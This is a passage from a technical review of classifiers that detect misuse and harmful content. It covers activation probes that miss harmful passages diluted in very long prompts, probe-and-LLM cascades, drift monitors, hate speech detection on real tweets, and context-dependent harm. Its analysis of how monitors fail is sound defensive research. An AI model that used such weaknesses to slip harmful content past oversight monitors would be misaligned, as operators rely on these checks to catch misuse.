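|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ |
| Attention weighting | Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ |
| Maximum | maxⱼ sⱼ |
| Maximum over windows | maxₜ (Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ), with each sum over the ten tokens ending at t |

The weight aⱼ is exp(q · yⱼ), where yⱼ is the token's activations after a small neural network has processed them, and q is a list of numbers learned in training. The probe therefore learns both how harmful a token looks and how much it should count. All the rules except the mean run in several heads, each with its own learned numbers, and the probe adds up the results.

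Suppose the threshold is 0, a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +4, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (200 − 50) / 100 = +1.5, and the probe flags the text. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mean is (200 − 9,950) / 10,000 = −0.975, and the probe misses the same passage. For a text of n tokens, the mean is 250/n − 1, so the probe misses the passage in any text longer than 250 tokens.

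Lowering the threshold for long texts would help only up to a point. If the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean score of n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The passage raises the mean by 250/n, so the means of harmful and harmless texts differ by 250/√n standard deviations (d′). This is 2.5 at 10,000 tokens but only 0.26 at 900,000, where no threshold separates the two well.

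Attention weighting moves the problem to longer texts. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the score stays positive up to 4,050 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, each harmful token would need about 4,500 times the weight to keep the score positive.

With the maximum, the passage scores +4 at any length.

### The price of taking the maximum

With the maximum, a single harmless token can also cause a whole text to be flagged. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text of 100 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. For a text of 900,000 tokens, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000, or about 59%. Keeping the longer text's chance at 1% would require that only about one harmless token in 90 million score above the threshold.

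Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum reduces false alarms from single tokens. If one harmless token scores +4 and the nine around it score −1, the plain average is −0.5 and the window isn't flagged, while a window inside the harmful passage still averages +4. But the Gemini probe weights the tokens in each window by attention, which can bring the false alarm back. If the lone token has 20 times the weight of each neighbour, the window's average rises to +2.4.

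Kramár and colleagues also tested an older method that keeps a moving average and takes its highest value. Each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. A single token at +4 after a long run at −1 brings the average to +1.5, so this method smooths very little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained probes with plain averages over 16 tokens. If 15 of those tokens score −1, the remaining token must score above +15 to cause a flag.

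Harmless texts with many technical terms remain difficult, because a window can contain several high-scoring tokens. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes flagged harmless expert discussions of biology for this reason, even when the training data included plenty of harmless text from the field. During training, they replaced the usual emphasis on the highest windows with the average of the K highest:

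S = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K windows with the highest averages z̄ₜ, with K = 8.

They also penalised uneven window scores in harmless training texts. With false alarms limited to 1%, the share of harmful conversations detected rose by 35.55% relative to earlier probes. The rule does not require evidence from eight separate places, because the windows overlap. Eight neighbouring 16-token windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single high-scoring token can belong to all of them. The penalty may therefore account for part of the gain. On more general conversations of about 300 tokens, a tenth the length of the weapons-related ones, the method did little better than its predecessor.

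### Results on very long prompts

To test long inputs, Kramár and colleagues combined programming requests with whole collections of code from GitHub. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful prompts included a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last collection.

The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of short prompts. They used the same prompts to set its threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The long prompts therefore tested both the merging rule and a threshold chosen without long examples.

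| Merging rule | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, trained with attention weighting | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, also used in training | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

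The mean probe flagged 0.9% of the long harmful prompts and 0.5% of the long harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. That fits the calculation above, in which d′ is almost zero at this length.

One maximum-based probe caught every long harmful prompt but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. If tokens were independent, one excessive score in about 1.6 million tokens would be enough to produce that rate. The researchers had trained this probe with attention weighting and switched to the maximum afterwards, so training hadn't specifically lowered the highest score in each harmless prompt. Using the maximum in training as well cut the false alarms to 7.8%. But a version of that probe with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts, and results for maximum-based designs varied widely between training runs.

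The windowed probe had the best balance of these six, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. The reported percentages fit a test of 231 long harmful prompts, so the probe's 3.0% miss rate would mean it missed seven. With so few misses, the true rate could be between about 1.5% and 6%. The probe missed a larger share of short prompts than of long ones, perhaps because the long prompts contained different requests that were easier to recognise.

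The balance also depends on how the operator weighs misses against false alarms. When the researchers gave misses a fifth of their earlier weight, the windowed design flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts, but it missed 10.0% of long harmful prompts and 16.7% of short harmful ones.

An automated search found a similar solution. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, started from the attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs that the researchers picked for comparison used a form of the maximum. The later one missed 4.8% of long harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of long harmless ones. Because the search received feedback from some long examples, it provides weaker evidence than the windowed probe that a design can handle long inputs without having seen any.

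### Training on long inputs

The attention probe failed because of its training as well as its formula. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, the probe missed only 1.3% of long harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of long harmless ones.

The earlier example suggests how this is possible. Veličković and colleagues proved that attention must spread out as a text grows if the attention scores stay within fixed limits, but a probe can learn wide limits. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so a harmful token gets 4,500 times the weight of a harmless one if its score is only 8.4 higher, and 20 times the weight if its score is 3.0 higher. The smaller difference gives the right answer on short training texts, so training does little to increase it.

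Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Activations for texts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that loaded them in parts. The windowed probe had nearly the same error rates after training only on short prompts. It has no general advantage, though. On a set of academic classification tasks whose training and test texts came from the same source, attention weighting did about as well as any other design.

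### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

An operator can also use a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens everything and one that takes more examines only the difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. It passes prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those that score at or above the upper one. A language model with written instructions classifies the rest.

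The best combination of the windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth (2%) of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Both shares are above 2%, so those prompts must have been cheaper to process than average, presumably because they were shorter. The margins of error are wide enough that the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving is too large to be explained that way.

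A cascade cannot catch a harmful text that the probe confidently passes. Under the mean rule, with the d′ of 0.26 calculated for texts of 900,000 tokens, a probe that sent 90% of the harmful texts to the language model would also send about 85% of the harmless ones. The probe therefore has to combine its scores well even when a better classifier checks the texts it sends on.

The language model must also cope with long inputs, and good results on short prompts do not guarantee this.

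| Prompted model | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite was only slightly worse than Flash on short prompts but missed nine times as many long ones. Pro missed more than Flash at both lengths and usually had fewer false alarms, which suggests that it has a stricter criterion for flagging prompts and no particular difficulty with long ones.

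Kramár and colleagues tried nine versions of the instructions on short prompts. Compared with the original, some reduced misses and others reduced false alarms, but none reduced both. This supports the expectation, based on Gupta and Tanwisuth's work on system prompts, that rewriting a prompted classifier's instructions mostly moves its threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weights. It flagged 0.05% of queries, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe sent on. Because the probe only selects traffic for a second check, its threshold can be low enough to produce many false alarms without blocking many users. The whole system needed about a fortieth of the computation of running a single large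 classifier on everything, but these figures don't measure recall, the share of harmful content that the system caught.

Another option that takes little compute is to have the model that held the conversation assess it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added a short request for a safety rating after each of Claude's replies. The model has already processed the conversation, so it only has to process the request and write a few words. At a 1% false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages treat the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, so harm that both methods miss doesn't lower them.

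### A probe with a memory

By November 2026, researchers had a probe that could follow long working sessions without averaging over everything in them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one built at the company Reflection AI for its language model Beam. It keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates each of them at every token:

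mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ.

Here mₜ is the memory after token t, cₜ is the new content, and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old content is replaced. Both gₜ and cₜ depend on the current token. If gₜ were fixed at one half, this formula would be the moving average from the Gemini study, which loses 99.9% of a token's influence after ten more tokens. A learned gₜ can stay near zero through thousands of lines of harmless code, so the memory can keep information about an earlier request.

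The training labels were also more precise. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled them by answering a fixed set of policy questions. These chunks are used only for training and scoring, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' remedy for long texts, and the probe reads each conversation continuously. A chunk's score is the highest token score within it. The training data contained about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens.

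The researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then tested the monitor on 6,282 other conversations. Kimi K3, a general language model, read each chunk with the preceding text and rated it according to a written policy.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations found | Harmless conversations flagged |
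|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

All four were about equally good at detecting that a conversation contained harm, but the probe with memory was better at locating it. The attention-weighted probe keeps a running average of everything so far, so a harmful request may keep its score high during the harmless replies that follow, which would explain its many false alarms on chunks.

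Part of the difference between the probe with memory and Kimi K3 comes from the probe's looser criterion, since it also flagged more harmless chunks. By the formulas used earlier, d′ is about 2.7 for the probe and 2.1 for Kimi K3, so the probe was also better at telling harmful chunks from harmless ones. But the probe had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same labelling procedure, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy and one attempt at each chunk.

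Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may be correct detections of mislabelled chunks. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% of those in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read flagged chunks from the harmful conversations, many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

A separate experiment suggests that the labels mattered at least as much as the merging rule. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes with memory, one on labels for each chunk and the other on a single label per conversation. They scored the probes with a version of AUC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 on users' requests, compared with 0.641 for the probe trained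 on conversation labels. On whole conversations, the probe trained on chunk labels scored lower, at 0.947 compared with 0.958.

Every monitor became less accurate as the amount of preceding text grew, although the probe with memory remained the most accurate. The longer conversations also differed in content, and only 29 reached 128,000 tokens, so the decline is not a reliable measure of dilution. False alarms were rare on 3,217 harmless programming sessions, some as long as a million tokens. The probe with memory flagged 0.56% of them and the attention-weighted probe 1.62%. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, but it judged each session as a whole and so had far fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

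On standalone requests, general language models detected harm better when false alarm rates were kept low. With its threshold unchanged, the probe with memory caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

The source of the training conversations also made a large difference. When trained only on synthetic conversations, the probe with memory scored 0.937 on new synthetic ones but 0.698 on those from real use and outside suppliers. Training it on a mixed set of about the same size raised the score on real-use and supplier conversations to 0.836 and lowered the synthetic score only to 0.930.

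## Hate speech detectors on one real day of Twitter

The probe with memory did much worse on real conversations when its training data were all synthetic. The performance of hate speech detectors seems to drop even more between academic collections and ordinary social media. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a random sample of tweets. Average precision, its main measure, was 40% on academic collections and 9.4% on the tweets. However, hate is rare on Twitter, and rarity lowers average precision even when a detector recognises hate equally well in both places.

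### How the tweets were chosen and labelled

Researchers often build hate speech datasets by searching for particular words or topics, so hate is far more common in them than in real traffic. Tonneau and colleagues started from every tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

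Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A hateful tweet attacked or threatened someone for belonging to a group, or promoted violence on that basis. Insults and swearing not based on group membership counted as offensive. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly neutral, so this is weak evidence of agreement on the difficult cases.

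The share of tweets that were hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language. At 0.7%, a set of 20,000 tweets contains only 140 hateful ones, and the Kenyan set had 31, so the results for any single set are rough.

### Average precision

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.3% of the time. Accuracy can also mislead on research collections. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), the language model gpt-oss-20b classified 75.7% of the posts in one collection correctly, but its macro F1, which gives each class equal weight, was only 0.483.

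Average precision measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. When posts are sorted from highest to lowest score, the precision at each hateful post is the share of posts up to and including that one that are hateful. Average precision is the mean of these values. If the only three hateful posts rank 1st, 4th and 10th, it is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6.

This metric needs no threshold, but it does need scores from the detector. GPT-5.1 returned only verdicts, so *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses plain precision and recall for it.

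Tonneau and colleagues tested popular open-source detectors, two small language models and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Perspective usually did best. The table gives its average precision on academic collections, the test suite HateCheck and the random tweets.

| Language | Academic collections | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
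| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |

The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so these levels are history. The effect of rarity is arithmetic and applies to any detector.

### The effect of rarity on precision

If π is the share of posts that are hateful, H is recall and F is the false alarm rate, then

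precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

A hypothetical detector flags 80% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 posts of each kind, it flags 400 hateful posts and 50 harmless ones, so its precision is 89%. Among 20,000 tweets, 140 of them hateful, it flags 112 hateful tweets and 1,986 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 5.3%, although its recall is still 80%. To reach 50% precision on the tweets at the same recall, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to below 0.6%.

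The rarity of hateful posts could account for nearly all of Perspective's drop in English. If a detector's scores for hateful and other posts follow bell curves of equal width, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8, its average precision depends only on how common hateful posts are.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Calculated average precision | Perspective in English |
|---|---|---|
| 69%, as in HateCheck | 95% | 95.1% |
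| 10%, assumed for the academic collections | 59% | 58.9% |
| 0.4%, as in the English tweets | 11% | 10.1% |

The sensitivity of 1.8 was chosen to fit the HateCheck result and the 10% share to fit the academic one, so only the last row tests the idea. If hate makes up more than 10% of the academic collections, Perspective ranks those posts less well than it ranks tweets. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and HateCheck contains deliberately difficult examples, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the fall from 95.1% to 10.1% does not by itself show that Perspective recognises less of the hate on Twitter.

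Rarity may also explain most of the difference between countries. The best detector had an average precision of 42.9% on Indian tweets and 9.1% on Kenyan ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the detector with 9.1% in Kenya would reach an average precision of roughly a third if hate were as common there as in India.

Recall at a fixed amount of human review measures misses better than average precision does, because rarity hardly affects it. If moderators reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20–40% of the hate in most of the sets. By reviewing 10%, they would find 70–90% in most sets, but only 40% in Turkish. For English, 10% would have meant reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day. The detectors therefore missed a great deal of hate at any practical level of review, although the fall in average precision exaggerates how much worse they were on real tweets.

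### One function at a time

Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to show what hate speech detectors get wrong. It tests 29 functions, each a particular kind of hateful or harmless statement, with short sentences written for the purpose. Many of these sentences come from templates in which only the name of the group changes. *HateXScore* (2026) still uses HateCheck's 3,728 examples.

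The words "hate women" can illustrate three of the functions. "I hate women" is direct hate. "I don't hate women" is harmless because of the negation, and "It is wrong to say 'I hate women'" is harmless because the writer quotes the phrase to condemn it. A detector that responds only to those two words gets the first example right and the other two wrong. A high overall score could hide this because the average function supplies only about 3% of the examples, so a detector could fail one function completely and still be right about 97% of the time.

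Detectors have trouble with quoted hate. Tonneau and colleagues cite the 2021 tests as early evidence of this and found the same error on Twitter, where many of the neutral tweets that detectors scored highest mentioned hate without expressing it. In one, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Other high-scoring neutral tweets were replies that may have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

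However, HateCheck's sentences are short and stand alone. A detector that recognises "I hate women" there may miss it in the middle of a long post, so a good result shows that the detector can handle a function in simple surroundings.

### Offensive posts, targets and languages

Many false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set. Swear words accompany hate often enough that detectors can learn to use them as a shortcut for identifying it. Because offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones, mistaking even a small share of them for hate lowers precision a lot. When moderators can review only a fixed number of tweets, these false alarms also cause misses by displacing hateful tweets from review.

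The groups under attack also differ. Political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, and in two-thirds of the sets it was more common than in academic collections. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the hateful tweets that the best detector ranked outside the top 1%. Political hate was overrepresented among these misses in 10 of the 12 sets, and gender-based hate in 7.

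The labels in the training data determine whether these are misses of known hate. Comparing people to vermin is a familiar form of abuse, and a detector that had learned to recognise it should do so whatever the target. But some definitions of hate speech do not cover political groups, and a detector trained on labels that follow such a definition would be correct, under that definition, not to flag the tweet.

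Hate based on religion, by contrast, was underrepresented among the misses in 10 sets, and hate based on race in 8. Tweets that only two of the three labellers considered hateful were overrepresented. A detector fails most clearly to recognise known hate when it misses an unambiguous attack on a group that its training data covered well. Such attacks seem to make up a smaller share of the misses than of hate in general, though Tonneau and colleagues give no figure for them.

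More recent models still detect hate against some groups better than others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models on hate against ten groups. Average detection scores ranged from 0.57 for hate against women to 0.69 for hate against LGBTQ+ people.

Average precision on the random tweets was 23.1% for the European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Sets with more labelled data did not have significantly better results, which counts against a shortage of training data as the explanation. Results were better where academic collections covered targets similar to those of real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. That correlation is based on 12 sets, and differences in how common hate was could have influenced it.

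*Explain the Flag* (2026) found that Llama-based models had lower precision in Greek than in English or French because they flagged too many harmless texts. Worse performance in a language therefore does not necessarily mean that a classifier misses more harmful texts.

### Updating a detector as language changes

The tweets come from a single day, but insults, topics and targets change while a detector is in use. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose watching for several kinds of change and, when any of these changes passes a set level, retraining the detector on a few well-chosen examples.

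They trained a small classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news articles, and tested it on comments from 2017. A general measure of change in the text stayed at 0.08, far below the 0.30 that would trigger an alarm. Yet the share of comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points.

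The update used 800 recent examples. About 60% were toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% were harmless ones that it was likely to flag, and the rest were those it was least certain about. The researchers also tested the method on a classifier trained on one collection of toxic comments and then used on another, DynaHate, which contains examples written to be difficult for detectors. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the recall, accuracy and share of missed comments that Xin and colleagues report.

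| Test | Recall before and after | False alarm rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Later Civil Comments | 84.5%, 87.8% | 21.5%, 21.1% |
| DynaHate | 71.1%, 85.2% | 63%, 71% |

On Civil Comments, the update caught a few more toxic comments without causing more false alarms. The gain on DynaHate overstates the benefit of retraining, because the researchers reset the threshold on new data for the updated classifier but not for the old one. At the old classifier's sensitivity (d′), a threshold low enough to flag 71% of harmless posts would have raised recall to about 78% without retraining, which is nearly half of the improvement. Even after the update, d′ was only about 0.5.

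Xin and colleagues also report higher recall than with an update on randomly chosen examples. However, the figures for the random update imply a different share of toxic comments in the test, so the comparison is hard to trust.

The method also needs labels for recent posts, both to measure misses and to choose toxic examples. If toxic posts were as rare as hate was on Twitter, someone would have to label nearly 70,000 randomly sampled posts to find 480 toxic ones.

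### Monitoring scores without labels

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample of scores from harmless prompts. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of recent scores at or below x and the same share in the stored sample. The largest difference between the two,

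D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_stored(x)|,

is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a set level.

Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the monitor took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm.

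But in these trials, the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts high scores, and those scores alone set off the alarm. As Leong notes, the test therefore measures whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. If a classifier missed hateful posts and scored them like harmless ones, D would not change.

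Rarity again makes detection difficult. In a simulation, the monitor reached 80% detection only when changed content made up at least 20% of the stream. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate when changed content made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. Hate of all kinds made up 0.7% of tweets on Twitter, so a new form of hate would be far below either level.

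Varied harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including stories, code and long conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator could reduce this rate by using equally varied traffic to set the alarm threshold.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt through conformal prediction. The classifier gives each item a set of possible labels, chosen to include the correct label about 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system gives no verdict. To keep the rate at about 90% after the traffic changes, the system gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic.

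This failed for three of the four classifiers. Their internal representations have so many dimensions that a simple model could separate old from new examples perfectly, so no old example counted as similar to the new traffic and all received the same minimum weight. On one collection of new prompts, Llama Guard's sets contained the correct label only 55.5% of the time. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised this to 88.5%. Leong measured that gain on only one kind of change, and every new example in the test was harmful, so it is uncertain how well compression would work on mixed traffic.

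A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show when it is failing either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues imitated an update to the underlying language model by slightly altering the internal representations that a safety classifier reads. The classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

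Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which retells a Financial Times report, language models have taken over about half of human review requests, and Meta wants to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

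In November, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. Employees gave the newspaper a different account, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. They also said that users find it harder to get such mistakes corrected, and that some of the remaining teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff.

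Both accounts could be true. The average over all languages can improve while results in some languages get worse, and a few employees' experience is not enough to estimate an error rate. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but this does not show how accurate they are in each language.

Neither account shows how much harmful content the systems miss. Meta's statement does not give the number of violations reviewers found, which is needed to interpret the 10% increase. If reviewers found 50 of every 100 violations, the systems would still miss 45, but if reviewers found only 20, the systems would miss 78. The statement also does not break the results down by surroundings, such as long posts, quotations or unfamiliar slang. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced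 reviewers, so a violation that those reviewers also overlook would not count as a miss.

Meta's regular reports focus on false alarms. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A company can reach such precision even with low recall by removing only the clearest cases.

The reports also use labelled samples to estimate prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. This is the closest they come to measuring misses, since it includes views of violations that no system flagged. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI for these estimates as well. If the labelling AI misses the same posts as the enforcement AI, the estimate will leave them out too.

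## Posts that are harmful only in combination

In the Twitter sample, whether some replies were hateful depended on the rest of the conversation. When the correct label depends partly on context, a classifier that ignores context will make mistakes, however well it analyzes the post itself.

### One phrase in three settings

The phrase "I'll bring the shovel" is harmless on its own, but the correct verdict depends on where it appears.

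| Setting | What the phrase does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a serious post, "I'm going to kill him tonight" | Offers help with a killing | Flag the reply |
| Quotation in a news report on the trial | Tells readers what the defendant wrote | Pass the report |
| Reply to a friend's post, "I'll kill my brother if he eats my leftovers again" | Continues a joke | Pass the reply |

When a phrase is harmful in some combinations and harmless in others, a classifier that receives only the phrase gives it the same label every time, so it is wrong at least once.

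Seeing the surrounding conversation helps a classifier only if it works out how the conversation relates to the phrase. A serious threat and a joke can both contain the word "kill", and the difference is whether the writer means it. If the conversation doesn't make that clear, the classifier should give an intermediate score so that the operator can send the case to a human reviewer. It should also allow the reply "Please don't", even after a serious threat, because the reply objects to the killing.

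Recent guard models handle some non-literal language well. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. The rest of that question explains the alarming word, but the meaning of a joke between friends may depend on an earlier post or on how well they know each other.

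### Image and text in VLSU

In *VLSU* (2026), Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple tested whether models can judge an image and a text together. One example pairs a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming on its own, but together they suggest a risk of suicide.

To build the benchmark, the researchers had a language model propose subjects for photographs and then retrieved real photographs of them. A model wrote a text for each photograph to match a chosen level of harm for the text alone and for the pair. Trained annotators, usually three per item, graded the text and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, and one of the researchers graded the image on the same scale. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm, as a history question might. Of the 27 possible combinations of grades for image,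 text and pair, 17 occurred among the 8,187 pairs.

The table gives the share of correct grades for six of the models tested.

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8% | 75.2% | 60.8% |

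Every model did worse on pairs than on either part alone, partly because combining the parts is difficult and partly because more of the pairs are borderline. Borderline items are the hardest to grade, and they make up 40% of the pairs, compared with 23% of the images and 18% of the texts. GPT-4o graded about 20% of borderline texts correctly, which implies about 92% for the other texts. At those rates, it would have graded about 63% of the pairs correctly. The larger share of borderline items could therefore account for more than half of its drop from 79% on texts to 51% on pairs.

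Results for particular combinations are better evidence. Models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only between about 20% and 55% of the time, depending on the model, when a safe image and safe text made an unsafe pair. The number of comparisons between annotators suggests that the benchmark contains only about 40 pairs of the second kind, so each model's accuracy on them could be off by some 15 points. That margin is too wide to rank the models, but chance doesn't explain the gap from 90%.

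Palaskar and colleagues also found that in 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had graded both the image and the text correctly. For a model as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that would be about 12% of all pairs. These errors include false alarms as well as misses, because models also tended to grade a pair as unsafe when either part was unsafe. For instance, a model might correctly grade a disturbing historical photograph as unsafe and a question about it as harmless, then wrongly grade the pair as unsafe.

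The researchers tried instructions that told models to work through the image, the text and their combined meaning before giving a grade. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 45.8 to 54.4 and the smallest Qwen model's from 42.3 to 51.4, but the three strongest models they tried this on changed by about one point or less. The best result was 65.3. Individual annotators scored 91.0 against the majority grade, though in a simpler test with two grades.

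In another test, models answered the pairs instead of grading them. When the instructions stressed helpfulness rather than harmlessness, Gemini 1.5's refusals fell from 62.4% to 10.4% for borderline pairs and from 90.8% to 53.9% for unsafe pairs. If a refusal counts as a flag, the criterion rose from −0.82 to 0.58, while d′ rose only from 1.0 to 1.4. As with the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, the wording mainly changed how readily the model refused.

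### How often the preceding comment matters

In a conversation, a comment's surroundings include its parent, the comment it replies to. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues measured how often seeing the parent changes people's judgments. One group of crowd workers labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without context, and another group labelled the same comments with the parent and the discussion title. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it.

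Although 5.2% is a small share of all comments, it is large compared with the share that were toxic. Sixteen comments were labelled toxic when shown with context, and nine of those had been labelled harmless without it. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels given without context would find only 44% of those 16. Some of the changes may be ordinary disagreement, since different people labelled the two versions and each version had only three judgments.

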